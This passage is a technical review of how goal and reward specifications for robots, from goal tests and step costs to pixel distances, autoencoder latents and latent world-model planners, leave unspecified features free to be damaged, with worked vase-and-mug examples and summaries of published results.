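Maximizing x forces y down to 0. With either of the other rewards, y has to fall a little to make room for x, but beyond that the reward doesn't determine its value. Because a goal test allows damage but doesn't guarantee it, the user might get a better world than the one they started with, or one slightly worse than the maximizer would have left.

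The theorem also assumes that all attributes draw on the same pool of resources, so that lowering any of them helps raise any other. This is often false in a room. For example, breaking a vase on the windowsill doesn't help a robot lift a mug. The assumption is much more realistic for an agent that works with money or electricity, which it could take from almost anything.

What pressure remains depends on the reward:

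| Reward | What the agent can still gain after first passing the test | When the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, no discount, a time limit | nothing | when arrival in time is certain |
| −1 per step until arrival, or a discounted reward on arrival | nothing | on arrival |
| minus the distance to the goal at every step, no tolerance | a smaller error | at an exact match |
| 1 for every step inside the success set, with no final step | more steps inside the set | never, if anything could move the mug |
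| as much as possible of some quantity | more of it | at the limit of what is feasible, if there is one |

A step cost or a discount rewards the agent for reaching the goal sooner. Until it arrives, the agent will sacrifice any feature the goal leaves out if doing so saves time, however much the user values that feature. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, shortening a 12-step route by one step raises the return from −11.36 to about −10.47, enough to justify breaking anything the goal omits. The damage is limited to things that lie along fast routes, that the agent can break to create a faster route, or that break by accident on the way.

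A reward for staying closer to the goal is harmless in the table of three rewards only because x = 4 is feasible. If the target were x = 5, which the robot can't reach, it would get as close as possible by raising x to 4.25 and lowering y to 0, exactly as if it were maximizing x. Physical robots nearly always have this problem because no arm places a mug with zero error, so they can always gain more reward from a steadier surface or a stiller room. A tolerance fixes this if the reward stops improving once the error is below ε.

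Rewards for remaining at the goal have a similar effect. The gridworlds of Turner and colleagues give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is on the goal square and 0 otherwise, in episodes of 20 steps. A robot could get the same reward for keeping a mug on a shelf, with no final step and γ = 0.99. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone permanently removes the mug, the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the return to about 91, and 0.01% raises it to about 99. The return can't exceed 100, but every further reduction in the risk increases it, so the robot has a reason to take precautions such as locking the kitchen door and guarding the key.

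This reward and the distance reward without a tolerance come closest to recreating the pressure described by the theorem. Under both, the agent keeps trying to get closer to a maximum value that it may never reach. How much it destroys in the process depends on how many free features it can use up to gain accuracy or security.

### Including every feature but weighing them wrongly

The omitted-attributes theorem would not apply if the human could name every missing feature and add it to the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses an attributes framework to study what can still go wrong. The agent's objective increases with every attribute the human values, but it may trade them off at different rates than the human would. For example, if the human values 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, the agent may produce too much b and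 too little a.

An objective is η-catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder is certain to bring expected human value down to η or lower, whatever optimization method the agent uses. When the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic objective that includes every attribute exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to the human. The frontier consists of the states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. For example, a restaurant agent's objective might include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The frontier includes a point with the most meals and no satisfaction, so optimizing some objective that increases with both leads there.

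In the happiness-and-beauty example with a lower bound of 0, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, each worth 4.25. An agent that maximizes x + wy, where x is happiness and y is beauty, goes to the end with no beauty when w is below 1/19 (about 0.053). It then behaves as if beauty were missing from its objective, much as a goal test does with an underweighted vase. With w = 0.5, the agent chooses a state near (3.74, 2.74), which has a utility of 6.47, only 0.17 less than the best state for the human. If the lower bound were −10, w would have to be below about 0.00005 for the agent to push beauty to its lower bound. For simple objectives like this one, including a feature with a roughly sensible weight prevents most of the harm.

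Cross and colleagues' result thus assumes less error in the objective than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and reaches a weaker conclusion. Under that theorem, every proxy that omits an attribute leads to a bad outcome once the lower bounds are low enough. Cross and colleagues show that a bad objective exists among those that include every attribute, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce it. They don't need the compactness condition or a shared pool of resources, but their bounded set of states limits how bad the outcome can be. Even then, the worst feasible outcome is possible only if the set or its boundary contains a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other, which they consider an unnatural shape.

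Two further results in the paper compare the human's and the agent's scores for whole states instead of using attributes. If the number of states is finite and none is perfect, one wrongly scored state can cause a catastrophe. In a continuous world, a catastrophic objective exists however closely the scores agree, because the disagreement can be confined to a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues call that construction "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural of the objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

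A goal test is catastrophic in their sense only if every method of optimizing it ends badly, so a test whose success set contains even one good state does not qualify, because some method would pick that state. "Mug on the shelf" is therefore not catastrophic, since the mug can be on the shelf with the vase intact. A robot with a step cost still breaks the vase if that is the fastest way to put the mug on the shelf.

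## Images as goals: pixel distance and autoencoders

A user who can't list every feature that matters can instead show the robot a photograph of the room as it should look. The function φ is then a camera, and the goal is its picture. The picture includes the vase and the lamp even if the user didn't think of them. It also includes shadows and the robot's own arm, which the user probably didn't mean to specify.

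### What a photograph leaves out

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, propose a standard robot task of bringing a room into a given state and compare several ways of specifying that state. They consider an image convenient and informative but underspecified. If an object doesn't appear in the image, any position outside the camera's view is consistent with the goal. An image may also fail to show that one object is inside another, since a closed cupboard looks the same with or without a mug in it.

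A single camera can't determine an object's position in three dimensions either, because a small object nearby and a larger one further away can cover the same pixels. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) therefore used two cameras at different angles for tasks such as lifting an object to a chosen point.

If two states produce the same image, no choice of distance or tolerance can separate them. A camera in front of the vase can't capture a crack in the back, and it can't capture the temperature of the coffee in the mug either, so both are free features.

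More images can make a goal less ambiguous. Batra and colleagues suggest giving the robot a video shot from carefully chosen camera positions, or letting it explore the room in its goal state beforehand. If the robot also explored the room in other states, it could learn which attributes matter. To score the robot, they test the positions of the relevant objects directly instead of comparing images, and a robot that disturbs the rest of the scene gets zero.

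### Pixel distance

The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. If I_i is the brightness of pixel i in the current image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G_i is its brightness in the goal image, the squared pixel distance is

‖I − G‖² = Σ_i (I_i − G_i)².

Suppose a camera takes a 64 × 64 black-and-white photo of the room with the mug, vase and lamp. The mug covers 30 pixels. If it isn't on the shelf, 60 pixels differ from the goal image, 30 where the mug should be and 30 where it is.

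| Difference from the goal image | Pixels affected | Change in each | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 40 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Lamp on | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mug not on the shelf | 60 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Arm out of place | 400 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Whole room slightly darker | 4,096 | 0.05 | 10.24 |

The direct route, which breaks the vase, and the middle route, which leaves the lamp on, both end with an error of 10. The detour ends with an error of 0, as does the middle route if the robot switches the lamp off again. A robot that plans at most 8 steps ahead can't consider either of the plans that end with an error of 0, so it has no reason to prefer leaving the lamp on to breaking the vase.

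The arm causes a bigger problem. If the robot delivers the mug but its arm stops in the wrong place, the error is 100. If it leaves the mug behind and moves its empty arm to the pose in the photograph, the error is only 15. A robot that minimizes pixel distance would choose the second plan.

Ebert and colleagues describe this failure. Their robot learned from its own random movements to predict the video that would follow a sequence of actions. For each task, it sampled many sequences, predicted the resulting images, scored them against the goal image, took the first action of the best sequence and planned again. When the score was pixel error, the arm and its shadows dominated it, and the planner often matched the arm's position but ignored smaller objects.

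Pixel distance weights each feature, as a list of coordinates does, but the weights depend on the camera and the lighting. If the camera were half as far from the vase, the vase would cover about four times as many pixels, and breaking it would add 40 to the error. Breaking a dark vase on a dark table would add much less.

Adding a tolerance to the goal test doesn't help. If a cloud darkens the room by 0.05, the squared error rises by 10.24, and a test loose enough to allow for that also accepts an image in which the vase is broken.

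Pixel distance is also a poor measure of progress. On a plain background, the mug's error stays at 15 until the mug begins to overlap its target, so carrying it most of the way across the room does not increase the reward.

Ebert and colleagues replaced pixel error with three other cost functions. In the simplest, the user clicks on a point on an object and on its destination, and the cost is the point's expected distance from that destination. The second uses a goal image to help track the point. The third is a classifier that infers the goal from a few pictures of successful outcomes, and it can learn, for instance, that the arm's position doesn't matter.

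Clicking on points again defines a goal by a few coordinates and leaves the same features unspecified. But a user can protect an object by choosing the same point as its start and destination. Ebert and colleagues tested this in eight arrangements where the robot had to push one object and keep another still. In images 64 pixels wide, their best model brought the target object 10.6 pixels closer to its goal on average, while the protected object drifted 1.5 pixels. An earlier model, which lost track of objects behind the arm, moved the target only 0.83 pixels.

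### Practising on imagined goals

Another response was to compress each image into a short list of numbers, a latent, and measure distance there. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, did this in a method called RIG. (Planning in learned features has since become a main line of work, mostly with latent world models, which predict how the latent will change.)

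RIG uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image s into a normal distribution over latents, q(z | s), and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from a latent z drawn from that distribution. Training minimizes

L = −E[log p(s | z)] + β D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which falls as the decoder assigns a higher probability p(s | z) to the original image. In the second term, D_KL measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution. The output can match the prior exactly for every image only if the latent contains no information about the image, so this term penalizes encoding information. The number β weights this penalty, and RIG uses β = 5.

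The method then works as follows:

1. The robot moves at random and records images, and the VAE trains on them. From then on, the latent of an image is the mean of the encoder's distribution.
2. For each practice episode, the algorithm draws a goal latent z_g at random from a normal distribution fitted to the latents of the recorded images. Nobody has to supply a goal.
3. At each step, the reward is −‖z − z_g‖, where z is the latent of the current image.
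4. The algorithm relabels its data with new goals, half of them drawn at random as in step 2 and half taken from later in the same trajectory.
5. After training, the user supplies a goal image, and the policy receives its latent.

RIG's distance-based reward is graded for any goal, so unlike hindsight experience replay, RIG can also learn from goals that the trajectory never came near.

Nair and colleagues tested RIG on five simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, pushing one puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a ball. RIG did better than the earlier methods on all five, and only RIG and an "oracle" that received the objects' true positions solved the hardest tasks. RIG beat the oracle with two pucks, perhaps because the oracle's reward had local optima. A policy trained with two pucks also worked when the scene contained one or none, which would be awkward to handle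 if the goal were a fixed list of coordinates.

RIG learned to push a puck with a real robot arm after about 25,000 steps of experience. In 15 test runs, the puck ended 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay using raw images and pixel distance.

That comparison changes both the policy's input and the reward, so it doesn't show how much the latent distance contributed. In a separate simulated test that changed only the reward, the robot learned faster with latent distance than with pixel distance. Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each latent dimension by the encoder's certainty about it, which seems better founded in theory, but plain Euclidean distance worked much better. They suspect that dimensions with very high certainty made some rewards enormous.

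These scenes suited an autoencoder because little in them could change except the arm and the task objects. An encoder that captured the largest differences between images would therefore capture most of what mattered for the task.

### What reconstruction keeps and drops

In a room with more in it, the encoder has to leave some things out, and the reconstruction loss favours features that explain many pixels. This is easiest to prove for a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, and Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived the optimal solution exactly.

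Suppose that the decoder treats each pixel as having random noise with variance η², and that the training images vary in several independent directions, such as "lamp on or off". Let λ be the variance of the pixels along one direction. The best linear VAE encodes that direction only if

λ > βη².

Encoding a direction reduces the reconstruction error by an amount that grows with λ. If λ is too small, the reduction is less than the added KL penalty, and the VAE treats variation along that direction as noise. If the reduction exceeds the penalty for more directions than the latent has dimensions, the VAE encodes those with the largest λ.

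In the room with the vase, if a feature changes n pixels by c each and is present in a fraction p of the training images, then λ = p(1 − p)nc². This is the squared error from the pixel table multiplied by p(1 − p), so a rare change has a smaller λ. The solution that Lucas and colleagues give also implies that, for any feature the VAE keeps, the latent moves a distance of √((1 − βη²/λ) / (p(1 − p))) when the feature changes.

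| Feature | Share of training images | λ | Latent shift if βη² = 1 | Latent shift if βη² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in its other position | 1 in 2 | 25 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Lamp on | 1 in 2 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Vase broken | 1 in 2 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Vase broken | 1 in 100 | 0.099 | 0 | 7.07 |

Pixel distance gave the arm far more weight than the lamp, with a squared error of 100 against 10. In the latent space, the two count almost equally, because a VAE rescales the directions it keeps so that they vary by similar amounts. This is an improvement, and it may partly explain why RIG's rewards worked better than pixel distance.

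A broken vase and a lit lamp had the same pixel error, but if only 1 training image in 100 shows a broken vase, a VAE with βη² = 1 encodes the lamp and not the vase, so breaking the vase doesn't move the latent at all. With βη² = 0.05, the VAE does encode the vase, and breaking it moves the latent more than three times as far as moving the arm does. The same rescaling causes this, because a rare change is large compared with the vase's usual variation. A broken vase can therefore have no effect on the reward or dominate it, depending on a noise setting and on how often vases broke during data collection.

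A deep network needn't follow these formulas, but Lucas and colleagues found that the noise level also affects which features deep VAEs keep. Several research groups have also seen small objects disappear from reconstructions. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) tested this by letting a trained game-playing agent act on a VAE's reconstructions instead of the real screen. The VAE mostly ignored the ball, which was only a few pixels wide. Giving more weight to the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decisions improved its score, though not always to the original level. *Dreaming* (2020) calls the problem "object vanishing" and describes it in Dreamer, an agent whose latents come from an autoencoder. Small or thin objects that mattered to the task were often missing from the reconstructions or appeared in the wrong place.

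More training could help, since a perfect reconstruction would include the ball, but *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) suggests that this would be slow. In its experiments, classifiers trained on images filtered to keep only the directions that explain the least pixel variance were always more accurate than classifiers trained on those that explain the most. Variance in natural images falls off exponentially from one direction to the next, so an autoencoder learns the useful low-variance directions last.

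The encoder can also make the opposite error and keep something irrelevant, such as a flickering screen in the background, because it takes up many pixels. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that models may preserve unnecessary detail when the relevant features fill only a small part of the image. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) adds that a powerful decoder makes this problem worse.

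Reconstruction works much better when someone chooses which parts of the image to reconstruct. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), agents had to ignore distracting backgrounds. Those that reconstructed the whole image did worst. Those that reconstructed only the relevant parts did best of all the reconstruction methods, although they still failed on one task. But the experimenters had told these agents which parts were relevant. In an ordinary room, the user would have to supply that information, which they had hoped to avoid.

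### Separating the scene from what changes in it

RIG has another weakness when scenes vary. Its random goals can come from any scene in the training data, so the goal may be to move a red puck when the only puck on the table is blue. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with a successor, CC-RIG ("context-conditioned" RIG).

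CC-RIG divides the latent into two parts. One encoder turns the first image of the episode into a context, z_c, and another turns the current image into z_t. The decoder receives both. Training penalizes only the information in z_t, so the model minimizes the penalty by storing everything that stays the same during an episode in z_c and using z_t for what changes. When the robot practises, it keeps the z_c of the current scene and samples only z_t at random, so the goals for a scene with a blue puck vary the puck's position but not its colour.

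This also removes z_c from the distance. The current and goal latents contain the same z_c, which cancels in the subtraction, so the reward depends only on z_t. The colour of the table, for example, no longer affects the reward.

In a simulated pushing task where the puck's colour changed between episodes, CC-RIG performed nearly as well as an oracle with access to the true positions, while RIG never improved on its initial random policy. On a real arm, Nair and colleagues trained both methods to push 20 different objects, starting from about three hours of random interaction. The objects ended a median of 14.0 cm from their targets with CC-RIG and 17.1 cm with RIG. With ten runs for each method and a spread of 7 to 8 cm, that difference could easily be chance. A second measurement, over 40 runs for each method, is more convincing. The average distance between the object's position in the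 final image and in the goal image was 57 pixels with CC-RIG and 94 with RIG, a difference of more than four standard errors.

CC-RIG also pushed objects that were absent from its training data, with a median error of 11.5 cm. All of these errors are large for a task such as placing a mug on a particular shelf.

Nair and colleagues say that their method captures what the robot can control and ignores what it can't, such as lighting. The training objective makes a slightly different distinction: it separates what changes during an episode from what doesn't. The hands of a wall clock move during an episode, so if they are large enough in the image, they belong in z_t even though the robot can't influence them. A vase that never broke during training belongs in z_c. If the robot later breaks it, the encoder has not been trained to record the damage in z_t, so the vase may well be a free feature.

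### Learning the distance from actions

In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) used the robot's actions, rather than image reconstruction, to learn a distance metric. As in hindsight relabelling, they treated the final image of a random trajectory as its goal and the recorded actions as a correct way to reach it.

Training a distributional planning network, or DPN, takes a short piece of a trajectory and goes through these steps:

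1. An encoder turns the first and last images into latents.
2. A planner starts with a random sequence of actions and predicts the latent that would result.
3. It adjusts the actions by gradient descent to bring the predicted latent closer to that of the last image.
4. Training changes the encoder and the rest of the network so that this procedure becomes more likely to produce the actions the robot actually took.

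Because many sequences can lead to the same image, the network learns a distribution over them instead of a single sequence. After training, Yu and colleagues keep only the encoder and use the distance between the latents of the current and goal images as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The clearest comparison comes from a task in which a simulated gripper had to arrange a rope of seven beads into a given shape. With the DPN reward, the beads ended about 0.05 cm from their targets on average. Rewards based on pixel distance, on a VAE and on an inverse model (a network that learns to predict which actions connect two images) all failed. The VAE and inverse-model distances, both measured in a learned latent space, fell to about zero as soon as the gripper reached its position in the goal image, whatever shape the rope was in. Ebert and colleagues found the same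 failure with pixel distance.

In a second simulation, a robot had to push two objects on a marble-textured table. DPN brought both objects close to their goal positions, the inverse model did so for only one, and the VAE made no significant progress. Yu and colleagues then had a real robot push a stuffed toy that had another toy beside it. The DPN policy pushed it to its goal, while the inverse-model policy got it to the middle of the table at best. That test had only three runs for each method and didn't include a VAE.

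The inverse model also learns from actions, so using actions isn't enough to make an encoder represent the rope. In most images, the arm's position reveals a lot about what the robot did. It isn't obvious why DPN avoids the same shortcut, since the arm's position would help it recover the actions too. Yu and colleagues support their explanation with experiments, not a proof.

In the room with the mug, DPN's training does not encourage it to encode the clock, because the position of the clock's hands doesn't help infer which actions the robot chose. It is less clear whether DPN would encode a broken vase. Training encourages this only if it helps infer the robot's actions, and the broken pieces may add very little if the image already shows where the arm went.

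## Distance in the latent space of a world model

A robot can use the distance between image latents to plan if it has a latent world model, a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. The robot predicts the final latent for each of many action sequences and carries out the sequence whose final latent is closest to that of the goal image. Ebert and colleagues' robot planned in a similar way but had to predict whole video frames.

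### How the planner chooses its actions

Many recent studies of this kind of planning examine LeWorldModel, or LeWM, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues presented in 2026. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, describe its planner, which works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a latent z_t and the goal image into a latent z_g. In LeWM, each latent is a list of 192 numbers.
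2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent five steps ahead. It then applies the same prediction to its own output four more times, which gives a predicted final latent ẑ.
4. The planner ranks the sequences by their terminal cost, C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, calculates the mean and spread of their actions, and draws 300 new sequences from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. This procedure, the cross-entropy method (CEM), runs for 30 rounds.
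6. The robot carries out the average of the last 30 sequences, takes a new picture and plans again.

The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) executes only the first action of the chosen sequence before taking a new observation and replanning.

In this system, φ is the camera followed by the encoder, and the terminal cost serves as d. The planner uses no tolerance and searches for the lowest cost it can find. The benchmark then measures success using true positions from the simulator. Nothing in LeWM's training ensures that the terminal cost agrees with that test.

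The terminal cost depends only on where a plan ends, so it doesn't reward speed. A plan that delivers the mug in 6 steps and then waits has the same cost as one that takes 12, as long as both end in the same state within the 25 steps. Unlike a step penalty, the terminal cost gives the robot no reason to prefer the direct route, which breaks the vase, over the detour. The further breaking the vase moves the final latent from the goal, the more strongly the planner should prefer the detour.

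### What shapes the latent

DINO-WM, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues presented in 2025, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues presented the same year, plan in much the same way as LeWM but get their latents from different training. (AC stands for "action-conditioned".)

| System | What shapes the latent | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that stays frozen | Euclidean, plus the robot's own coordinates by default |
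| V-JEPA 2-AC | pretraining on video | L1, the sum of absolute differences |
| LeWM | predicting the next latent in recordings of the task itself | squared Euclidean |

LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would make prediction trivial, so the training loss includes a second term that keeps the latents spread out.

The choice of norm can change which errors matter most. Suppose a misplaced mug changes one number in the latent by 3, while a lamp left on changes 20 numbers by 0.5 each. The L1 distance is 3 for the mug and 10 for the lamp, so a planner that minimizes it would turn off the lamp if it could fix only one of the two. The squared Euclidean distance is 9 for the mug and 5 for the lamp, so a planner that minimizes it would move the mug instead.

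DINO-WM's default cost depends partly on a goal given as coordinates. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* that DINO-WM solved 100% of their trials in a large maze when its cost could use the agent's true coordinates, but only 70% when it used only images.

Neither DINO-WM nor LeWM is better on every task. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them on PushT, the single-cube task, Reacher (a two-joint arm that must match a pose) and TwoRoom (a dot that must go through a doorway into another room). For goals 25 steps away, published success rates are higher for LeWM on PushT (96% to 74%) and for DINO-WM on the cube (86% to 74%). At 50 steps, in the paper's own tests on 50 episodes per task, LeWM did better on the cube (64% to 46%) and DINO-WM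 did better in TwoRoom (94% to 56%).

A world model can also predict perfectly and still have unsuitable distances. For example, its latent might have one coordinate for the mug and one for the vase. Leaving the mug on the table moves the final latent 1 unit from the goal along the mug's coordinate, and breaking the vase moves it 1 unit along the vase's. If the encoder is changed to multiply the vase's coordinate by 0.1 and the predictor is adjusted to match, the predictions are as accurate as before, but breaking the vase adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the goal instead of 1.

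*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves a general version of this result. Any invertible linear change to the latent coordinates leaves prediction exact, and if the directions from a state to two goals are linearly independent, such a change can make either goal the nearer one by any ratio. LeWM's second loss term limits such changes by pushing the latents towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. But that spread comes from the training recordings, so LeWM, like CC-RIG, may not register a broken vase if no vase broke in them.

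### When the latent is too coarse for the test

The planner can choose between two end states only if their latents differ noticeably. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, checked this on a task where a simulated arm stacks one cube on another. A trial succeeds if the hand comes within 2 cm of its position in the goal state and the stacked cube within 4 cm. They fitted a linear regression to estimate the hand's position from LeWM's latent, and its median error on new images was 3.2 cm, which exceeds the 2 cm tolerance. The features of three frozen encoders also gave errors above 2 cm: 3.1 cm for a small DINOv2, 2.1 cm for a large DINOv2 and 4.0 cm for V-JEPA 2.

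Hara and Suzuki use a linear regression because the planner measures straight-line distance in the latent space, but this regression can be a misleading test of what the latent contains. For example, if the latent moved around a circle as the hand moved, each position would have its own latent and nearby positions would have nearby latents, but a linear regression would still recover the position poorly. The error was also smaller in the predicted final latents that the planner scores. Its median was about 1.5 cm, and 26% of cases fell outside the tolerance. Coarse latents may well cause some failures on this task, but the 3.2 cm figure probably overstates the problem.

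Their remedy adds a term to the training loss for each quantity k that the success test uses, such as the hand's position:

L = L_wm + Σ_k (λ_k / d_k) × [mean ‖W_k z_t − p_t^k‖² + mean ‖W_k ẑ_t − p_t^k‖²].

L_wm is the world model's original loss, p_t^k is the recorded value of the quantity at time t, d_k is its number of coordinates, and λ_k sets its weight. W_k is a linear map that estimates the quantity from a latent. The first mean is over latents from the encoder, and the second is over those from the predictor. Both use the same W_k, so the encoder and predictor have to store the quantity in the same way. This matters because the planner subtracts one latent from the other. After training, Hara and Suzuki discard W_k and plan with the same inputs and distance as before.

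Training with this loss on the hand's position cut the median error to 0.14 cm. To see whether it also improved planning, Hara and Suzuki ran the original and modified models on the same 2,000 trials per task. Each goal was the state that the recorded demonstration reached 25 steps later.

| Task | A trial succeeds when | Original success | Change with the loss on every tested quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
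| PushT | the combined position error of agent and block is under 20 pixels, and the block's angle is within 20° | 91.5% | +3.5 points |
| Cube | the cube is within 4 cm | 68.5% | +3.4 |
| Reacher | every joint is within 0.05 rad | 85.0% | −1.7 |
| Stacking | the stacked cube is within 4 cm and the hand within 2 cm | 30.1% | +5.05 |
| Coffee machine | the coffee pod is within 4 cm and the hand within 2 cm | 34.0% | −0.6 |

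Neither decline is statistically significant. On Reacher, the recordings count full turns of a joint, so identical images can have different target angles and the network can't learn the correct angle. On the coffee task, a version trained on the pod's position alone gained 3.9 points. Each of the four manipulation tasks therefore has a version that gains 3 to 5 points, but on the coffee task that version isn't the one that covers everything in the test.

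Each result also comes from a single training run. The statistical tests account for random variation in the choice of trials but not in training, which may be considerable. Five stacking models trained on both the hand and the cubes, with different seeds or weights, gained from 1.35 to 11.35 points.

A more accurate readout doesn't always improve planning. On the stacking task, training on the hand alone gave the most accurate hand readout, but overall success fell by 1.3 points. It rose by 5.9 points in trials where only the hand had to move and fell by 8.2 points in trials where the arm also had to carry a cube. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the hand readout error fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, while success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Hara and Suzuki don't know why success fell. They tried rescaling the latent's dimensions and measuring distance along the directions that encode the hand,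 but neither restored the original success rate.

### When the distance misreads the latent

A planner can also fail when the latent contains all the information it needs. In TwoRoom, the image depends only on the dot's position, so You et al. could place the dot at 1,882 positions and compare LeWM's terminal cost at each with the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For one start and goal, the correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. Some distant places had a much lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed episode the dot got stuck in one region. One attempt ended 93 pixels from the goal, among the 5% of positions with the lowest cost.

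The latents contained the dot's position. Methods that used nearest neighbours to arrange the latents on a flat map recovered the layout of the two rooms, while methods that used straight-line distances folded the map onto itself. You et al. conclude that the latents lie near a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them can pass through regions that don't correspond to any image.

For example, suppose the latents lie on an arc that covers 300° of a circle with radius 1, and the goal is at one end. The far end is 5.24 units away along the arc but only 1 unit away in a straight line, because the arc nearly closes. As a robot moves along the arc from the far end, its squared distance to the goal rises from 1 to 4 at the point opposite the goal, then falls, and drops below 1 only after the robot has traveled 240°. If the robot's planner minimizes squared distance and can't look that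 far ahead, the robot stays at the far end.

The neighbourhood graph cost measures distance along the surface. You and colleagues encode 5,000 training images as nodes v_1, v_2 and so on, and join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. They then calculate the length D_ij of the shortest path between every pair of nodes. For a predicted final latent q and a goal latent g, the cost is ‖q − g‖ if each lies in the other's immediate neighbourhood. Otherwise it is

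C(q, g) = min over i, j of ( ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖ ),

where i runs over the four nodes nearest to q and j over the four nearest to g. The encoder and predictor stay the same.

You and colleagues compared this with LeWM's usual cost on 300 start and goal pairs for each task and distance. They also ran 100 of those pairs on three tasks with a simulator in place of the predictor, so that every prediction was exact. At the farthest goals, the success rates were as follows:

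| Task | Steps to goal | Straight-line cost | Graph cost | Straight-line cost, exact predictions | Graph cost, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher | 100 | 81% | 100% | not run | not run |
| Cube | 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| PushT | 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

The straight-line cost does badly even with exact predictions, and giving its planner four times as many candidate sequences raised success by at most 3.2 points. This is strong evidence that the cost itself is the problem for distant goals. Better search can still help a lot when the goal is 25 steps away. Jiang and colleagues kept LeWM's goal cost but trained the predictor on its own outputs and started the search from a better guess at the actions. They averaged 96% success across the four tasks, compared with a published 86% for LeWM.

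The graph cost solves far fewer of the PushT and cube trials, where the robot has to make contact with an object. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it but cannot lift it. Sakib and colleagues' own implementation of the graph cost solved every trial in a medium-sized maze but only 11% of PushT trials with goals 150 steps away. About two-thirds of the links on its PushT routes moved the block by more than 15 pixels at once, which no recorded push had done.

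They also measured how heavily the straight-line cost weights different objects. In nine simulated tasks, they independently moved a robot's hand and the object it was supposed to handle. Moving only the hand by 5 cm gave a cost 2.6 to 14 times as high as leaving only the object off target by its tolerance. Pixel distance has the same bias towards the arm. With the straight-line cost and exact predictions, the planner solved none of 72 episodes. The features contained the object's position, since a linear regression could recover it.

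Changing only the goal image, to the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, let the planner solve 65 of those 72 episodes, because matching the demonstrator's arm also moved the object. Sakib and colleagues' own planner finds such intermediate targets automatically by linking recorded frames into a graph and aiming a few moves ahead on the shortest route. On PushT, they gave jumps between recordings three times the weight of recorded moves, and success at 150 steps rose from 5% with LeWM's planner to 71%.

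Intermediate targets also constrain what happens on the way to the goal. If every recording showed a robot carrying the mug around the vase, each target image would come from that detour and show the vase intact. But if even one recording showed the robot going through the vase, the shortest route could follow that recording instead.

### Learning or extending the terminal cost

A robot can also learn a better terminal cost from experience. Mylonas and Spyropoulos keep a frozen image encoder, I-JEPA, and train a small network A, the adapter, which transforms latents before the planner compares them. The new cost c(z, z_g) is the mean squared difference between A(z) and A(z_g). Training starts near the goal, where the original distance works reasonably well:

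1. The robot plans from nearby starting points with the current cost and records which attempts succeed.
2. For two consecutive images from a successful attempt, training asks that the later image l cost less than the earlier image e by a margin m. The loss is max{0, m + c(l, g) − c(e, g)}.
3. Failed attempts supply further pairs. An image ranks higher if it resembles images from successful attempts at the same goal.
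4. The robot repeats the process from starting points farther away.

With held-out goals in a two-room environment, success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 trials. In a U-shaped maze, it rose from 41 to 48 out of 50. The adapter also worked to some extent in two-room layouts with the wall and doorway moved, where the cost ranked pairs of positions correctly 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%. The method needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded. It also needs starting points all around the goal, and would need many more of them in a world with more than a ball's two coordinates.

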